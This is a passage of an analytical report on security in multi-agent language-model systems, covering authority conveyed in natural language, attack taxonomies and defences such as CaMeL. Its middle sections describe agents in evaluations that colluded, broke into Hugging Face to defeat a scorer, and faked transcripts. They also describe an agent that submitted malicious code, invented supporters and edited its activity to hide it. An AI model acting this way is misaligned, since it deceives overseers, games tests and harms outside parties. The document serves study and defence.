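Engineers have dealt with late messages, impostors and borrowed permissions for decades in distributed systems, which are sets of computers that work together by exchanging messages. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares these systems to teams of language models. In both, each part sees only some of the whole, the parts work at the same time, they communicate through messages, and any of them may fail.

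Much of the objection is right. Sending an order before an objection to it arrives is an ordinary timing fault, and the check that blocked the order was ordinary software. Authentication, which establishes who sent a message, and delegation, which lets one party act with another's authority, are old subjects too. *ResidualAuth* (2026), on permissions that a user can take back from an agent, cites a formal logic of access control in distributed systems that Abadi and colleagues published in 1993. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) calls for cryptography that makes each agent's authority traceable, step by step, to a grant from a human. A developer who ignores this work and relies on a prompt telling agents to be careful is probably making a mistake.

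The comparison fails when agents convey authority in ordinary language. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that agents' messages can be ambiguous and that their failures may be errors of meaning, whereas traditional theory often assumes well-defined faults such as a crash. When one language model tells another that "finance seems happy with this", the second can mistake the sentence for an approval. This can't happen in a conventional payment system, where an approval is a record with a fixed format.

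Signatures help less between agents than in a conventional system. A signature shows who produced a message and that nobody has altered it since. An agent that summarises a signed message produces new words, which the signature doesn't cover. The agent can sign its own summary, but that proves only that it wrote the summary. If the reading agent signs "the lawyer needs the contract by noon", the sending agent can verify who wrote the sentence but can't tell that it was based on a stranger's email.

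Developers can avoid part of this problem by storing each permission as a separate record that only the user can create and only the tools check. Agents can still discuss what to do in ordinary language, but nothing they write can create a permission. A false claim that finance had approved a payment would therefore not authorize it, although the sending agent could still use a genuine permission to send the contract to the lawyer and send it to the wrong address.

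To avoid that error, the agent has to judge which of the other agents' statements to believe, and making it more suspicious of all of them won't solve the problem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments that show why. In one, an agent relied on four sources, one of which lied. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, but the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. In the other, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and each decisive fact was known to only one member. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, though a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. More suspicion would protect an agent from the liar, but it would also make a group more likely to dismiss the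 one member who knew a decisive fact.

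## When the agent itself does the attacking

Agents in two separate evaluations in July 2026 behaved much like attackers, unlike the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Some broke into a company's systems, and another tried to get malicious code into a public software project. No outsider had directed them, and the organisations running the tests hadn't asked for these actions. It is hard to say whether such an agent is the attacker or one of the weaknesses.

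### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to test how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent has broken into the system protecting it. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the specified way.

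METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software store. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, and reached private code and database records. Most of the agents stopped abruptly early on 12 July, probably because something outside shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

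Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned full marks, so they didn't need anything from Hugging Face to pass. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts (the records of what they did) and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. OpenAI had never set up that check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

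METR inferred this motive partly by having AI agents analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysis labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. It ranked the scorer as the main interest for about 60%. METR didn't check these labels in detail. It also ran the analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and couldn't rule out that the model's answers were misleading.

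### The test with Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, set agents a security challenge on a simulated network. It deliberately gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

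In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, and calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI published its own follow-up the same day, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where,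 when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

### Three readings of the two events

There are at least three ways to understand what these agents were, and each leads to different expectations and repairs.

| Reading | What it predicts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is an adversary with a goal | It looks for another route when one closes, and may hide what it is doing | Contain and watch it like a hostile insider |
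| The agent is faulty because somebody specified its objective badly | Harm occurs where tasks are impossible or limits unclear, and stops once somebody corrects them | Repair the tasks, instructions and training |
| The agent is a component whose behaviour is a weakness of the operator's system | Harm depends on what the agent can reach, and other capable models would behave similarly there | Restrict access and monitor every run |

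The Hugging Face agents kept looking for other routes. They tried to swap the programs they were supposed to attack for easier ones, alter their transcripts and tamper with the grading. At least 96 transcripts contain faked results, all apparently from small tests. But the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, and METR found very little reasoning about hiding from people. The agents also showed some restraint. When one asked the others whether it should email a researcher for access to private data, another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first dropped the idea.

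Mythos 5 fits the description of an adversary better in one respect, because it deceived real people. But AISI found no attempt to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's own systems. Both events look more like cheating in an exam than hostility towards the victims.

The impossible tasks give some support to the second reading, since METR thinks they drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat. AISI had likewise misconfigured some of its prompts, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering.

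Clearer instructions would probably not have been enough, though. OpenAI's instructions stated that only the specified flaw counted, and the agents discussed that rule at length. One acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In AISI's test, some of the runs with unsanctioned actions had all the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly. When AISI (2026) replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks.

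The second reading could still hold if the badly specified objective was in the training rather than the prompt. If training rewarded agents for passing tests by any means that worked, they may have learned to pursue a pass even when this harmed other people. This is plausible, but METR's agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. It would also make the second reading very similar to the first, because an agent that pursues a passing score by forbidden means has a goal, and bad training would only explain where that goal came from.

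The third reading explains much of what happened at OpenAI. An agent had already gained administrator access to the same software store on 26 June, when agents were also using it to leave each other messages. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some evaluations, replaced the store and erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. At AISI, nobody had built live monitoring for the evaluation. General security monitoring eventually detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

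But the environment can't be the whole explanation, because different models behaved differently in AISI's evaluation. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The other five models took none in 44 runs. The samples are small, and the runs weren't fully independent, because later agents found and reused accounts left by an earlier one. Some of the five may also have been too weak to attempt anything similar. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) adds some evidence from fully simulated tests, in which GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models. An operator who accepts the third reading therefore has to consider both which model to use and how to contain it.

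A third set of incidents is the easiest to attribute to the operator's weakness. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes Anthropic's account of three cases in which models reached real organisations' systems from another company's test environment. The prompt described the setting as an offline simulation, although it had live internet access, so the mistake about what was real began with the people who set up the test.

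Both organisations acted on more than one interpretation of what had happened. OpenAI deactivated the research model that made up about 95% of the attackers and restricted access to it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and a review of how the institute designs its evaluations.

### What it takes to have a goal

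An agent's persistence is weak evidence that it has a goal of its own. A program that retries a failed download all night is persistent, but few people would call it an adversary, even if the download were illegal. Adapting to obstacles is better evidence but not conclusive, since a navigation program also finds another route when a road is closed, even though the driver chose the destination.

A more demanding test is whether an agent's choices depend on what it believes would bring about some outcome. It should adopt new means that seem to help and drop old ones that prove useless. This is close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

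Some of the behaviour at OpenAI meets this test. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their task because they expected the scorer to disqualify anyone who had seen it too early. In fact, the flag would have earned a pass. The warnings make sense only if the agents were both aiming to pass and mistaken about the scorer.

Another piece of evidence comes from an agent that coordinated much of the cheating. It assigned other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in its test. They found none, and it seemed to abandon the attack. If its goal had been access to Hugging Face, the missing connection wouldn't have mattered. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget. For agents like this one, the goal was a passing score, access to Hugging Face was a step towards it, and the exposure of private data was an effect.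 Other agents joined with no clear aim beyond finding something useful.

It is less clear whose goal it was. Several agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to collect information for the others, so wanting to pass their own tests can't explain what they did. METR describes a general tendency to help "peers", and one researcher noted that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration. Nearly all of the agents ran the same model, so it may be easier to attribute the goal to the group than to any single agent.

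#### The sceptical view

A sceptic would say that the agents had no goals of their own, only the objective the operator supplied. A language model continues text, and its training data contains plenty of stories about hackers. The agent that greeted the message board with "OH MY GOD!" might have been writing what a character in such a story would say. The sceptic would add that calling the software an adversary draws attention away from the people who gave it an internet connection. The sceptic can also cite AISI's findings. If Mythos 5 gives invalid justifications for its actions, its written reasoning is weak evidence of why it acted, and METR's account of motive relies heavily on written reasoning.

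That last point should lower confidence in the percentages, but they aren't the only evidence that the agent had a goal. An investigator can see what faking results or inventing supporters for a piece of code was suited to achieve without trusting the agent's explanation or assuming that it felt anything. The goal wasn't simply the operator's, because OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, and a faked pass would have spoiled the measurement. Treating the agent as an adversary needn't excuse anyone else, just as a robbery doesn't excuse a bank for leaving its vault open.

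An AI agent can be the adversary for as long as its run lasts, in the limited sense that it can have an attacker's goal without malice or a lasting aim. Someone who steals a contract for money, for example, may have nothing against its owner. The sceptic has a stronger case about malice and lasting aims. Neither investigation established that an agent wanted harm for its own sake or had an aim that would outlast its task, and AISI can't yet be certain when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

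### Whether the weaknesses change with the reading

Siddik points out that one step in the Hugging Face incident, in which agents got past the limits on their network access, was both a failure to keep the agents' objective within bounds and a technical escalation path. An investigator who looked only at the objective might correct the tasks and leave the route open. Looking only at the escalation path might lead them to close the route but give the next agents another impossible task.

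The systems had weaknesses however the agents' behavior is interpreted. Some of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, its software store didn't keep users apart, and its agents could alter the records of their own actions. Working Hugging Face credentials were exposed on the internet. At AISI, the prompts contained errors, internet access was open, and nobody was watching the runs live. A human intruder could have used several of these weaknesses, and a malfunction could have triggered some of them.

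Only the model's readiness to break limits it recognises seems to change category between readings. The first treats it as part of the threat source, and the third treats it as a weakness. It can be both, because a weakness may lie in trained behaviour and an operator can retrain or replace the model.

So the list of weaknesses stays the same, but an investigator who considers only one explanation is likely to miss some of them. Someone who suspects a badly specified objective would quickly find the impossible tasks but might never check whether the transcripts were genuine, since ordinary malfunctions don't forge evidence. Someone who suspects an adversary would check the transcripts first and might never notice that the tasks had no legitimate solution.

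## How well current taxonomies keep the notions apart

To avoid settling on one explanation too early, an investigator can work through a published taxonomy, but its categories will influence what they look for. The theft of the contract is a good test of these taxonomies because its facts are simple. While the mail assistant was preparing a summary, a hidden instruction made it send a whole folder to a thief.

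The thief's goal was to steal one contract, and the technique was prompt injection. One weakness was that the model did not keep instructions apart from data, and another was that the mail tool could send files to strangers without approval. The components involved were the model, the file tool and the mail tool. The effect was the loss of the whole folder.

### The leak in two mixed lists

Microsoft's April 2025 white paper uses failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a system can fail and the possible effects of each. The paper sorts 27 failure modes into security and safety. It also separates *novel* failures, which occur only in agents, from *existing* ones, which agents make more serious.

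The leak fits "cross domain prompt injection", Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. It also fits "agent compromise", in which an agent receives new instructions that an attacker controls, and "excessive agency", in which nobody has properly limited what an agent may do. The same list includes all three, although prompt injection is a technique, agent compromise is the result of a technique, and excessive agency is a weakness.

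Microsoft keeps a separate list of eight effects. The leak would count as "agent action abuse", in which the agent keeps its original intent but also serves the attacker's. The list is little help in telling failures apart, because Microsoft lists the same six possible effects for all six novel security failures and none for existing failures, including prompt injection.

Microsoft also draws the line between security and safety inconsistently. In one of its examples, a user discussing a database record tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. Microsoft classes this as a safety failure, although losing a table is a loss of integrity and so meets its definition of a security failure. In its example of excessive agency, a manager asks for advice about an employee who is performing badly, and the agent dismisses the employee. Microsoft classes excessive agency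 as a security failure, although neither example involves an attacker.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* introduced version 2.0 in June 2026, after a year of testing deployed agents by attacking them. The new version makes seven additions, which again belong to different categories. The last column of the table below classifies them in this report's terms.

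| Addition | What happens | Closest notion |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plug-in or tool description from elsewhere contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Point of entry |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent | Effect on the agent |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent claims permissions that nobody checks | Technique and weakness |
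| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Hidden text or images instruct an agent that operates a screen | Technique |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases later steps | Technique |
| MCP or plug-in abuse | An attacker exploits the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools | Component |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools or its rules for asking approval | Effect that helps later attacks |

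The leak could now also count as goal hijacking. If the thief had first asked the assistant what tools it had, the leak would involve capability disclosure too. Microsoft found that many of its most damaging attacks depended on such details, and that testers often got them just by asking.

The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which OWASP (2025) published in December 2025, is shorter and more widely known. *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by one of the list's leaders (Sotiropoulos, 2026), illustrates the first risk, "agent goal hijack", with a leak much like this one. An assistant asked to summarise an email thread follows a hidden instruction and sends earlier messages and attachments to an outsider. But the leak also fits the second risk, "tool misuse and exploitation", and the slides list almost the same consequences for both: stolen data, manipulated output and hijacked workflows.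 The third risk, "identity and privilege abuse", fits less well. Its example is a confused deputy like the mail assistant, but it has inherited another agent's credentials.

OWASP's titles mix the notions as much as Microsoft's do. "Insecure inter-agent communication" is a weakness, "unexpected code execution" is an effect, and "rogue agents" are a threat source. Sotiropoulos illustrates "rogue agents" with the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database. That title draws attention to the agent's character, but Replit's fix was to separate the development and live databases.

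According to Fidelis Security, a security vendor, each entry has a description, common vulnerability patterns, examples of attacks and steps to reduce the risk. A developer who reads the whole entry will therefore find some weaknesses, even if its title names something else.

### The leak in schemes with separate fields

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, grew out of a "threat matrix" that Microsoft produced with MITRE and 11 other organisations in 2020. It arranges techniques under *tactics*, which are an attacker's reasons for using them, such as gaining access or getting data out. In ATLAS's terms, the leak is a sequence that starts with prompt injection and ends with exfiltration of the folder.

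Most ATLAS tactics are intermediate aims, so there is one for the thief's attempt to get data out but none for wanting a contract. The "impact" tactic covers damage the attacker is trying to do, so it doesn't cover the other documents in the folder, which the thief never wanted. It also doesn't cover the user's accidental deletion of a year of mail, since every tactic assumes an adversary.

Of the five schemes, the one Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Agents of Chaos* in November 2026 separates the notions in the most detail. They complain that common attack names confuse the material that carries an attack, the mechanism that makes it work and its effect. Their record for the leak would list indirect prompt injection as the causal mechanism, email as the delivery channel and the moment the assistant processes the message as the activation condition. Other fields would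 cover the component affected, the ability the attacker abused, the attacker's objective and the resulting impact. The thief's wish for a contract would therefore go under objective and the loss of a folder under impact.

Baek and colleagues published their cross-dimensional taxonomy in September 2026. They write a threat as T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩, where each letter stands for a set of labels:

- S is the set of surfaces affected, such as memory or tools.
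- B is the set of boundaries through which the attack enters or spreads.
- P is the set of security properties it violates.
- A is the set of agent architectures in which researchers have tested it.

For the leak, S would contain "reasoning and planning" and "action and tools". B would be the boundary between agent and tool, because the email reaches the model through the mail tool. P would include confidentiality, goal integrity and the integrity of actions and authorisation. A would be "single agent". The labels have no order, so they can't show that the model read the email before it opened the files. The formula also has no term for the thief's reason for wanting the folder.

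| Scheme | Attacker's goal | Technique | Weakness | Component | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No | Mixed into failure modes | Mixed into failure modes | Mixed into failure modes | Separate list |
| OWASP | No | Mixed into risks | Mixed into titles and described within entries | Mixed into risks | Mixed into risks |
| MITRE ATLAS | Partly, as tactics | Yes | No | No | Partly, as intended impact |
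| Truong-Le and colleagues | Yes | Yes, as causal mechanism | No, part of the mechanism | Yes | Yes |
| Baek and colleagues | No | As the name of a threat family | No | Yes, as affected surface | Partly, as violated property |

None of the five has a separate field for the weakness. Even the format Truong-Le and colleagues propose for reporting attacks omits it, although a description of the mechanism usually implies a weakness. An organisation that wants to count leaks by weakness would have to add something like a CWE number. Microsoft's testers included a suitable heading in their January 2025 ontology, three months before the company published its mixed list.

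### What "goal hijacking" names

The "goal" in "goal hijacking" is the agent's, though the phrase is easy to misread as describing what the attacker wants. In the leak, the agent's goal changes from summarising the mail to sending a folder to a stranger, while the thief wants the contract throughout.

Microsoft added goal hijacking to version 2.0 of its taxonomy because version 1.0 had not clearly separated how an attacker compromises an agent from the attacker's aim of changing what the agent pursues. Version 2.0 defines goal hijacking as using instructions that appear to fit a legitimate task but silently redirect the agent's ultimate goal, without fully compromising the agent. This is an improvement, but redirecting the agent is only an intermediate aim, and attackers with quite different goals can share it.

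An attacker can also succeed without changing the agent's goal, or change it and still fail.

| | The thief gets the contract | The thief does not get it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent's goal changes** | The assistant follows the hidden instruction and sends the folder | The assistant tries to send the folder, but the user refuses to approve the message |
| **The agent's goal stays the same** | The user asks the assistant to send the contract to a lawyer, and it uses a false address that the thief supplied | The assistant ignores the thief's message |

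The false address requires no hijacking, because the assistant is still doing what the user asked but is wrong about a fact. A defence that looks only for changes in the agent's task would miss it. An agent can also lose its original task without an attacker. According to Summer Yue, OpenClaw deleted emails after it lost the instruction to wait for approval.

The schemes disagree about whether the leak is goal hijacking. Sotiropoulos's example suggests that it is. Under Microsoft's definition, the answer is unclear if the assistant still delivers the summary, because it has then kept its original goal. Truong-Le and colleagues have a class for manipulation of goals, tasks and planning, but it excludes ordinary cases of an agent following injected instructions, so they would class the leak as prompt injection. Counts of goal hijackings under two schemes could therefore cover different kinds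 of incidents.

OWASP's name for the risk has varied. OWASP (2025) called it "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in the press release for the list, and Sotiropoulos's slides use both "goal" and "behavior". "Behavior" may be the better word, because logs show an agent's actions but not its goal.

Baek and colleagues list goal hijacking as a threat and *goal integrity* as the property it violates. They define an agent as having goal integrity if it pursues its authorised objective "without adversarial redirection". This definition doesn't clearly cover a case like OpenClaw's, where a software process may have removed part of the objective.

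Their distinction between three levels of successful attack is more helpful. *Model compromise* changes what the model writes, *agent compromise* changes the agent's goal, plan or chosen action, and *system impact* is an unauthorised or harmful change that someone can verify. Goal hijacking is agent compromise. The loss of the folder is system impact, which a check on outgoing mail could prevent even after the hijacking succeeded.

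### Counting attacks by mechanism

Truong-Le and colleagues screened 186 sources and kept 98, including research papers, security advisories and incident reports available by July 2026. Each source needed enough technical detail to identify an attack path, a security effect or a safeguard. They excluded ordinary model errors, hallucinations, bias and general losses of performance, so the assistant's misreading of "Clear out last year's mail" would not count.

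Two coders worked through the sources independently. A resolver then settled their differences by checking the sources against fixed rules. The final data contain 284 "atomic" attacks, meaning attacks that the rules treat as single units. The rules for splitting and merging cases are:

1. Two cases are separate attacks if their causal mechanism or attack surface differs materially.
2. They are also separate if a difference in the attacker's access, the delivery, the point of insertion, the condition for activation or an indispensable target makes the process a different one.
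3. Differences in wording, model, experimental setup, objective or impact are not enough on their own.
4. An attack that passes through several stages or has several effects can still be one attack. Each attack belongs to exactly one primary class.

Under these rules, the theft of the contract and the stranger's deletion of a year of mail are probably the same attack, because both use hidden instructions in an email and differ only in their objectives and impacts. Moving the instructions to a web page would not necessarily create a new attack either. A malicious program in an attachment would be a different attack, because it would depend on running code instead of on the model following text.

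The attacks fall into eight classes.

| Class | Attacks | What places an attack there |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | The agent treats data as instructions |
| Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | 70 | The attacker manipulates a tool or its description |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | 34 | The attack needs poisoned material in a lasting store |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | Interaction between agents is central |
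| Backdoors | 19 | A trigger activates hidden behaviour |
| Computer-use and coding-agent attacks | 24 | The attack exploits how such agents run actions or code |
| Skills and supply-chain attacks | 51 | The attack needs a reusable component, such as a package |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | 11 | The attacker alters the choice of goal, the state of the task or the planning |

In one disputed case, an agent's hidden behaviour took effect when the agent used a tool. One coder chose the tool class because the harm appeared there, while the other chose backdoors. The resolver settled on backdoors because the trigger had caused the compromise and the tool was only where it became visible. Classifying the case by its visible harm would have recorded the effect instead of the mechanism.

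Several classes are named after components or points of entry, so the classes are less purely causal than their description suggests. A malicious instruction in a tool's description belongs to the tool class, even though it works for the same reason as the thief's email, which is that the model treats data as an instruction. Counting only the 57 prompt injection attacks would therefore underestimate how often attackers exploit that weakness.

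The coders agreed on the class in 78.6% of the cases they could compare, with a kappa of 0.75 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). That is a good result, but it covers only 159 attacks that both had identified. Together the coders had found 367 possible attacks, but both had found only 164 of them (45%). They had much more trouble agreeing on what to count as an attack than on how to classify it. Truong-Le and colleagues report agreement for nine fields, but not for the attacker's objective or the impact, so it is hard to know how reliably coders can distinguish those two.

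Coding objectives separately from attack classes showed how the two relate, which a list of classes could not. Of the 70 attacks on tools, 52 sought an unauthorised action, and of the 34 attacks on memory, 15 sought lasting control. An attack's class therefore gives some indication of the attacker's objective but doesn't determine it. All these figures come from published research and disclosures, so they don't measure how often attacks happen.

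### Which purposes each kind of scheme serves

A developer with one afternoon to review a new agent is better off with a list that mixes goals and weaknesses, such as OWASP's. Its ten titles are easy to remember, and a developer who reads "tool misuse" knows to check what the tools can do. In comments that OWASP published with the list, one security executive said that teams were asking where to start. Apostol Vassilev, lead author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks and a member of the board that reviewed OWASP's list, called the list "immediately actionable".

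Microsoft describes its taxonomy as "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist" and recommends asking of each failure mode whether it can occur in the system, under what conditions, and whether anything would detect or prevent it. Overlapping categories do little harm in this kind of review. A developer who considers a missing approval step under two headings loses a few minutes and may notice something they missed the first time.

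The mixed lists also cover accidents better. Microsoft's includes misunderstood instructions, and OWASP's "cascading failures" can begin with an ordinary fault. A developer who relied only on ATLAS or on Truong-Le and colleagues' classes could prepare well for theft but overlook accidents, such as a system misunderstanding a user's request to tidy an inbox.

The same overlap can lead a company to count losses more than once. Suppose it expects two leaks like this one a year, at $100,000 each, for an expected loss of $200,000. If its risk register lists both leaks under goal hijacking, tool misuse and privilege abuse, the rows add up to $600,000. *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure*, a guide to risk registers for firms, tries to avoid such errors by separating causes, risk events and impacts. Its events must not overlap because its method estimates how often each one could happen and how much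 it could cost.

Separate fields alone don't prevent double counting. Baek and colleagues list the theft of access tokens in two of their 32 threat families, once as an abuse of credentials and once as a failure of isolation. Truong-Le and colleagues prevent double counting in their data by giving each attack one record and one primary class. Applying that rule takes a lot of difficult judgement, as their coders' results show, and few development teams could manage it.

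Separate fields reveal gaps better than a list of ten risks does, because a list has no empty cells to show what is missing. Baek and colleagues recorded architecture in its own field, so they could see that ten of the 11 benchmarks they examined test only single agents. Truong-Le and colleagues recorded the type of each safeguard and found that only two of 452 were for recovery after an attack. An empty cell still needs interpretation, because it may represent a neglected danger or a combination that can't occur.

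Recording the violated property separately from the boundary crossed also prevents misleading comparisons. Baek and colleagues describe one study in which an attacker altered messages between agents and another in which one agent extracted personal data from others. Both attacks cross the boundary between agents, but they violate different properties. Arranging agents in a chain made them particularly vulnerable to altered messages, while chains were generally among the arrangements that leaked less personal data. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different attackers and ways of communicating, but they would appear to under a scheme that recorded only the boundary.

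ATLAS is better suited than the mixed lists or Baek and colleagues' labels to planning a test that imitates a real attacker, because its tactics and techniques can form a sequence. Truong-Le and colleagues' fields are the best starting point for an incident database, but they would need a separate field for the weakness and the option to leave the attacker's objective empty. The database could then include both the thief's leak and the user's accidental deletion, and a search for tools that act without approval would find both.

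## What the distinction changes for defence, reporting and law

After a year of mail was lost, the assistant's maker could try to keep out people like the stranger, repair the weakness the stranger used, or make a wrong deletion less damaging. Some of these measures would not have helped the user who typed "Clear out last year's mail".

### Defences against the attacker, the weakness and the effect

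| Defence | What it acts on | The stranger's hidden order | The user's ambiguous order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of malicious text | The attacker's intent | Blocks it if the detector recognises it | No help |
| Ban on the sender | The attacker | Blocks later messages from that address | No help |
| Keeping instructions apart from data | The weakness | Blocks it | No help |
| Limit of 20 deletions without approval | The weakness | Reduces the loss | Reduces the loss |
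| Thirty-day bin for deleted mail | The effect | Makes the loss reversible | Makes the loss reversible |

A detector looks for signs that somebody means harm, such as an order to the assistant in the middle of an email, but it can also interfere with honest work. *CT0* (2026) describes tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does tasks such as banking and office work while an attacker plants instructions in the data it reads. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks, and attackers succeeded in 16 of 64 attacked runs. One guard cut the successful attacks to four, but the agent then completed only 13 ordinary tasks. With a second guard, two attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 ordinary tasks, so a large loss of usefulness isn't inevitable.

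Both guards faced only two fixed attacks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, call inspecting text for malicious content an arms race, because attackers respond to each new detector by finding a way round it.

Banning accounts works against a user who keeps trying to get forbidden answers out of a chatbot, but it doesn't suit the attack on the mail assistant, where the only account the assistant's maker could ban is the victim's.

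One way to address a weakness is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Progent, one of the defences that *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) compares, derives a permission policy from the user's request and enforces it whenever the agent uses a tool. If the user asked for an email summary, the policy could let the agent read mail but not delete it. Cruder restrictions can prevent an agent from completing most of its tasks. In a banking test reported in *The Same Zero* (2026), a filter that limited the agent's tools reduced successful attacks from 4.3% to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 86.6% to 25.0%.

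A defence that acts on the effect limits the harm an agent can do once it has gone wrong. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that refuses a harmful action at the boundary of the agent system, tells the agent that the action did not happen, and instructs it to carry on with the rest of the user's request. The attack success rate fell from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On more open-ended tasks, it completed noticeably fewer while under attack. The system still has to decide which actions to refuse, whereas keeping deleted mail in a bin requires no such decision.

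A recycle bin for deleted files doesn't help against theft, because nobody can undo the disclosure once a thief has read a contract. The closest equivalent safeguard against theft is to hold outgoing messages until the user approves them.

Measures aimed at a weakness also prevent accidents that involve it, but measures aimed at attackers can't, because an accident has no attacker to detect or ban. Suppose a colleague emails the user, "Please delete the old drafts", meaning the user's paper copies, and the AI assistant treats the sentence as an instruction and deletes the files. Keeping instructions separate from data would have saved the drafts, even though nobody attacked the system.

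### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes CaMeL, a system that keeps instructions apart from data without relying on a model to distinguish them. The model that chooses the actions never reads outside text, an idea Willison had suggested in 2023.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design with a plan much like this one. The user asks the assistant to tell Bob that the meeting is at three, and Bob's address is somewhere in the morning's mail.

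1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the language Python: fetch the morning's mail, find Bob's address in it, send Bob the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the mail in a variable whose contents the privileged model doesn't see.
3. To find the address, the interpreter passes the mail to a *quarantined* model. This model has no tools. It can only return a value of the type the program asked for, in this case an email address.
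4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and keeps track of which values depend on which others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose one of the morning's messages contains a hidden order to delete last year's mail. The order may well change the quarantined model's output, but that model has no delete tool, and the program has no step that deletes anything. The order can't add such a step because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the mail. Security specialists call this protection *control-flow integrity*.

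The attacker can still change the data. A false message might give a new address for Bob, and the quarantined model might return it. The program would then follow its plan and send the attacker what was meant for Bob. Only the labels and the policy can catch this. A policy could refuse to send a private document to any address that came from a stranger's email, or ask the user first.

CaMeL would therefore have stopped the stranger from deleting the mail, since a request for a summary produces a program with no deletion in it. The hidden text could still have falsified the summary. If the user types "Clear out last year's mail", the instruction is genuine and comes from a trusted person, so the privileged model may write a program that deletes four thousand messages. CaMeL's separation of data from instructions would not prevent this, although its maker could add a policy that requires confirmation.

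### CaMeL's results and costs

CaMeL blocks attacks very well on AgentDojo, but reports differ on how much it reduces the agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports results for an adapted version of CaMeL's published code. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the competing design. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the reduction on the same benchmark as comparatively modest.

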